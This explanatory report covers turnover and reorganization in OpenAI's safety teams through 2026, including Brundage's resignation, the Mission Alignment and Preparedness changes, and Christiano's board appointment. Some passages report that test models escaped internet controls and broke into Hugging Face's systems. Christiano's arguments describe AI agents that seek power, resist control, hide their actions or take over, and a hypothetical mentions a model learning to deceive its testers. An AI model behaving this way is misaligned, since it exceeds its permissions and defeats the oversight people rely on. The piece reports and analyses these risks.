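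Her departure also removed a member from the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, Mądry, Schulman and Weng were the members who ran safety teams. Six months later, none of them still ran one. Altman had also left the committee by then, and OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why.

Andrea Vallone's departure followed a year later. She led model policy, a research team that worked out how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive situations, such as when a user was in a mental health crisis or had become emotionally dependent on it. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that she had told colleagues she was leaving. OpenAI confirmed that she would leave at the end of 2025 and said it was looking for a replacement. Her team would report to Heidecke in the meantime.

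Vallone left while OpenAI faced growing scrutiny over ChatGPT, and she later joined Anthropic's alignment team. She did not publicly criticize OpenAI, and the timing alone doesn't show whether she left because of the pressure, a disagreement or a better offer.

### Miles Brundage and AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage gave a much fuller explanation. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a policy researcher, then as head of policy research, then as senior advisor for AGI readiness. His teams had started OpenAI's red teaming program, in which outside testers try to make a model misbehave. They had also led work on the first several system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models.

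By October 2024, his job was to advise executives and the board on whether OpenAI could handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the world could. That month Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, gave several reasons for resigning:

- **Freedom to publish.** OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it put out, that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's own policies on them, but for him they had "become too much".
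- **Independence.** He thought that working at OpenAI must have biased him somewhat, and that people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Policymakers also tended to dismiss warnings about rapid AI progress as hype when they came from the industry.
- **More useful work outside.** He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about the gaps he saw at OpenAI. He believed he could do more about the world's readiness from elsewhere.

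His most quoted line was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he said the world wasn't ready either. But he thought OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and said that being unready now was different from being off track to be ready in time. He thought recent additions to the board were a step in the right direction, but the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

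Brundage argued that AI companies would not necessarily give safety enough attention without regulation. A company that can't verify its competitors' precautions may assume they are cutting corners and do the same. He noted that this was "not a comment specifically about OpenAI". He did not accuse OpenAI of being less prepared than its rivals or of breaking a safety promise, and he still recommended working there in many or most cases.

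Some retellings made Brundage sound more critical than he was. He wrote that employees should take seriously how their conduct shapes the company's culture, which is closer to a reason for conscientious people to stay. 金融界 reported him as writing that to stay at OpenAI is to accept its values by default. He also called for cooperation with China on AI safety and warned that treating AI as a race against autocratic countries could encourage corner-cutting. Obsolete presented his call for cooperation as a break with Altman, but Brundage did not say he was disagreeing with him.

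He thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, for comments on earlier drafts of his statement, so he may have softened it. But OpenAI had dropped its threat to departing employees' equity five months earlier, and he was willing to say publicly that the company was unready for the technology it was trying to build.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested another motive. OpenAI had gradually narrowed Brundage's job as it hired senior policy staff, and had just moved his economics researchers to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer thought the move might have been "a final straw". This is a reasonable guess, but Brundage did not give this reason and did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions.

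OpenAI's spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would let Brundage "have an impact on a wider scale". The company offered him funding, credits to use its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The economists stayed with Chatterji, other members joined various teams, and Brundage helped transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building. Because some of the team's work continued, Obsolete's *End of an Era* goes too far in treating Brundage's departure as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. But at least one researcher who had worked with him resigned afterwards, telling colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place at OpenAI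 for that kind of policy research.

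## How did safety come under the research division, and who leads it now?

OpenAI reorganized its safety work three times between February and July 2026. By the end, its safety teams reported to Mia Glaese, a research executive, and several of their former leaders had left.

### Joshua Achiam and Mission Alignment

Joshua Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern and became a research scientist working on AI safety. On September 25, 2024, the day Mira Murati announced she was leaving, Sam Altman put him in charge of a new team called Mission Alignment. The team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist".

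The team's name has caused confusion about what it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo said it seemed to be. In the TechCrunch story *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) quoted OpenAI as describing work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like Superalignment's subject. But TechCrunch appears to have rewritten that sentence, because the version Ftrain copied describes a team for explaining OpenAI's mission to the public and its own staff.

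The rewritten version fits the other evidence better. Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting the mission, and Data Phoenix added that the team had to check whether OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Achiam wrote that as chief futurist he would support the same mission by "studying how the world will change". None of this is technical research on controlling superhuman models, which OpenAI assigned to a separate alignment team. If Mission Alignment replaced any earlier team, it was AGI Readiness, because Mission Alignment took over some of that team's projects when Miles Brundage left.

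Closing Mission Alignment still mattered, because a team that compares the company's conduct with its mission can object to things that no test of a model would detect, such as a business plan. It is not public whether the team ever changed a decision this way.

Achiam was chief futurist for about five months. He told colleagues on July 7, 2026 that he was leaving after nearly nine years, and gave no single reason, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. He planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs. His last day was probably July 24, the date Chang (2026) gave for the exit of a top safety and policy executive in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*. OpenAI did not name another futurist when he left.

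### Johannes Heidecke and the July 2026 merger

Three days after Achiam told his colleagues, WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving too. In *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Zeff (2026) linked his departure to an attempt to integrate the research and safety teams more closely. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since Lilian Weng left in late 2024. The Next Web listed his work as model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and rule-based rewards, which train a model by scoring its answers against written rules.

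Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), all the safety teams would report to Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under the old structure, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Neither PYMNTS nor The Next Web reported a reason from Heidecke for resigning.

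It is unclear how long Glaese had been head of alignment, because the public record does not clearly show who took over when John Schulman left that job in August 2024. Heidecke's work also included model alignment, so research and Safety Systems may have split responsibility for it for some of that time. The merger ended any such split by putting one person above both.

Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This makes sense for problems that arise in training. If a training method teaches a model to deceive its testers, a safety team that works with the researchers could get them to change the method, while a team that first sees the model a few weeks before launch can do little except add filters or ask for a delay.

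Critics replied, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product. Chen's reasons for the merger make this worry more serious, because faster training and shorter release cycles leave less time for safety work. Glaese, who is now responsible for that work, belongs to the division that has to keep up the pace. If Jain wants another month of testing and a research team wants to launch, the first senior person who can settle the disagreement has a stake in both the testing and the launch.

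But the old structure offered less independence than critics of the merger might suggest. The head of Preparedness, for example, could never block a release. Being close to research has not guaranteed influence either, since Superalignment had trouble getting computing power. So the merger's effect probably depends more on whether Glaese can win arguments with Chen and Altman than on the reporting line.

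Gizmodo acknowledged that safety jobs might keep moving because the industry is immature and OpenAI is still working out where in the process it needs them. It also noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had cut back safety procedures to release products faster. That was a fair summary in July, but the next reorganization was harder to explain as simple integration.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

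Preparedness had no permanent head for most of 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised the post at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job was within Safety Systems and mainly involved working out how someone could misuse a model, running tests, setting risk thresholds, and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported. Scandinaro wrote that AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was little time to deal with them.

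Less than six months later, OpenAI disbanded the team, according to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the newspaper's account that the team closed at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing.

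OpenAI denied this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article. It added a note about the denial at the top and left the article unchanged.

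Both sides agree that senior staff now divide the work by subject, and that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI in a new job studying the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. They mostly disagree about whether people who work on the same subject and report to the same boss are still a team when they no longer have a dedicated leader.

OpenAI's denial would be more convincing if its spokesperson had named a new head of Preparedness instead of naming Jain, who was already responsible for all of Safety Systems. The Financial Times' word "disbanded" may be too strong if the same people still work together, but OpenAI seems to have dropped the post it had spent months trying to fill.

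Dividing the work could improve it. A biologist who works with the people building a model may learn about a dangerous ability sooner, and The Next Web noted that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". But dividing the work also risks leaving nobody to consider the results together. For example, a model might fall just short of the threshold in both biology and cybersecurity and still alarm someone who saw both results. Jain could review them together, but she also has to oversee the everyday safety of OpenAI's products.

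The timing made the report more worrying. In July, OpenAI models that the company was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The Next Web observed that the Preparedness Framework was meant for that kind of decision, and that OpenAI had not said who made it. The slowdown is good evidence that OpenAI could still hold back a model after the reorganization, but it is little evidence of whether the new arrangement helped, since the tests behind the decision may have begun under the old one.

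OpenAI also decided to rewrite the Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would add safeguards earlier in development, monitor models more closely throughout, and use more computing power to understand how they reason and act. OpenAI said these steps were a response to the incident and part of a wider effort to tighten its standards.

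The most recent public information as of December 2026 puts these people in charge of the staff teams:

| Work | Who leads it | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and safety | Mia Glaese, vice president | July 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain, appointed as interim head | August 2026 |
| Preparedness | Separate leaders for each subject, under Jain | August 2026 |

The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in August, without "interim". That could mean she had the job permanently, or it could just be shorthand.

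### Did safety leaders leave faster than other executives?

Two more people with safety-related jobs left that summer, which made four departures in about six weeks, including Achiam and Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had been at OpenAI less than a year when the Financial Times reported her exit in August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*.

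But OpenAI was losing executives from almost every part of the company. Business Insider counted 12 departures in 2026 by mid-August. Fortune (2026) listed three from April: Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science; Bill Peebles, who ran the video app Sora; and Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, and Fidji Simo, who ran applications, stepped down in July for health reasons. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August.

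Some of these exits resemble the ones in safety, and OpenAI evidently reorganized people out of their jobs in other areas too. Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to "special projects" in April, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported, and left four months later. Achiam also lost his team, got a new title and left within months. Peebles resigned a few weeks after OpenAI said it would shut down Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

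Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributed the wider changes to strategy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One anonymous source called the departures a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Axios discussed the safety departures separately, and there is no sign that the source meant Heidecke or Achiam.

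OpenAI doesn't publish how many executives it has in each area, so it's unclear whether safety leaders left at a higher rate, though four is a lot for what must be a small group. The difference in how OpenAI replaced them is clearer. When it announced Dresser's exit, it already had a replacement, Dali Rajic, formerly president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, according to Fortune (2026). Heidecke's job went to an interim head, and nobody took over Achiam's. Within a month, OpenAI had also lost Agarwal and moved Scandinaro, so few of the people who had judged its models' most serious risks that spring were still doing so in August.

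### Paul Christiano's return and the Safety and Security Committee

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the nonprofit's and the company's boards. According to the Foundation, he is a full member of its board but only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models.

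The committee has become much more powerful since OpenAI created it in May 2024. At first Altman led it, and it made recommendations on safety and security (Fortune, 2024). That September OpenAI made it an independent board committee without Altman, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. It now has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra, which came out the week before Christiano's appointment, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). According to the same article, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents.

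Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He believed that people could soon lose control of AI permanently, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptably small. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He wrote that his decision was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every AI company by conduct and results they can verify.

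Christiano feared that AI systems might take over the work of improving AI. OpenAI had predicted that its models might fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then make the systems better at AI research, which could lead to further improvements. He thought six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and could lead to superintelligence.

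Christiano also argued that training AI agents by reinforcement learning might teach them to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this risk was more than theoretical. He expected that if companies built superintelligence without much better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it, and he thought most people could die.

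He put the risk of such a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while warning that these were rough personal beliefs. He thought that reducing the risk enough would take coordination between countries. In the meantime, companies could share evidence about their risks, agree on common safety standards and slow down when necessary.

The committee's power over releases only partly addresses this worry. An AI system that speeds up research inside OpenAI could become dangerous before anyone proposes to sell it, and a veto on its release would then come too late. The Foundation describes the committee's remit more broadly, as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls for its research systems. It is less clear whether the committee can order a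 pause in training, a power that would matter more to Christiano's argument than control over launches.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also means that one of the government's most experienced evaluators won't evaluate models.

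He was still on the board and the committee in mid-November, when he gave a higher estimate. In a podcast interview, he said the chance of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

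Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. He said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, because a rival could otherwise steal them and race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety. He estimated that fixing the security problems would take at least months, possibly six to 12. He acknowledged that few people shared his view. He thought such a pause was reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but he did not say where any of his fellow directors stood.
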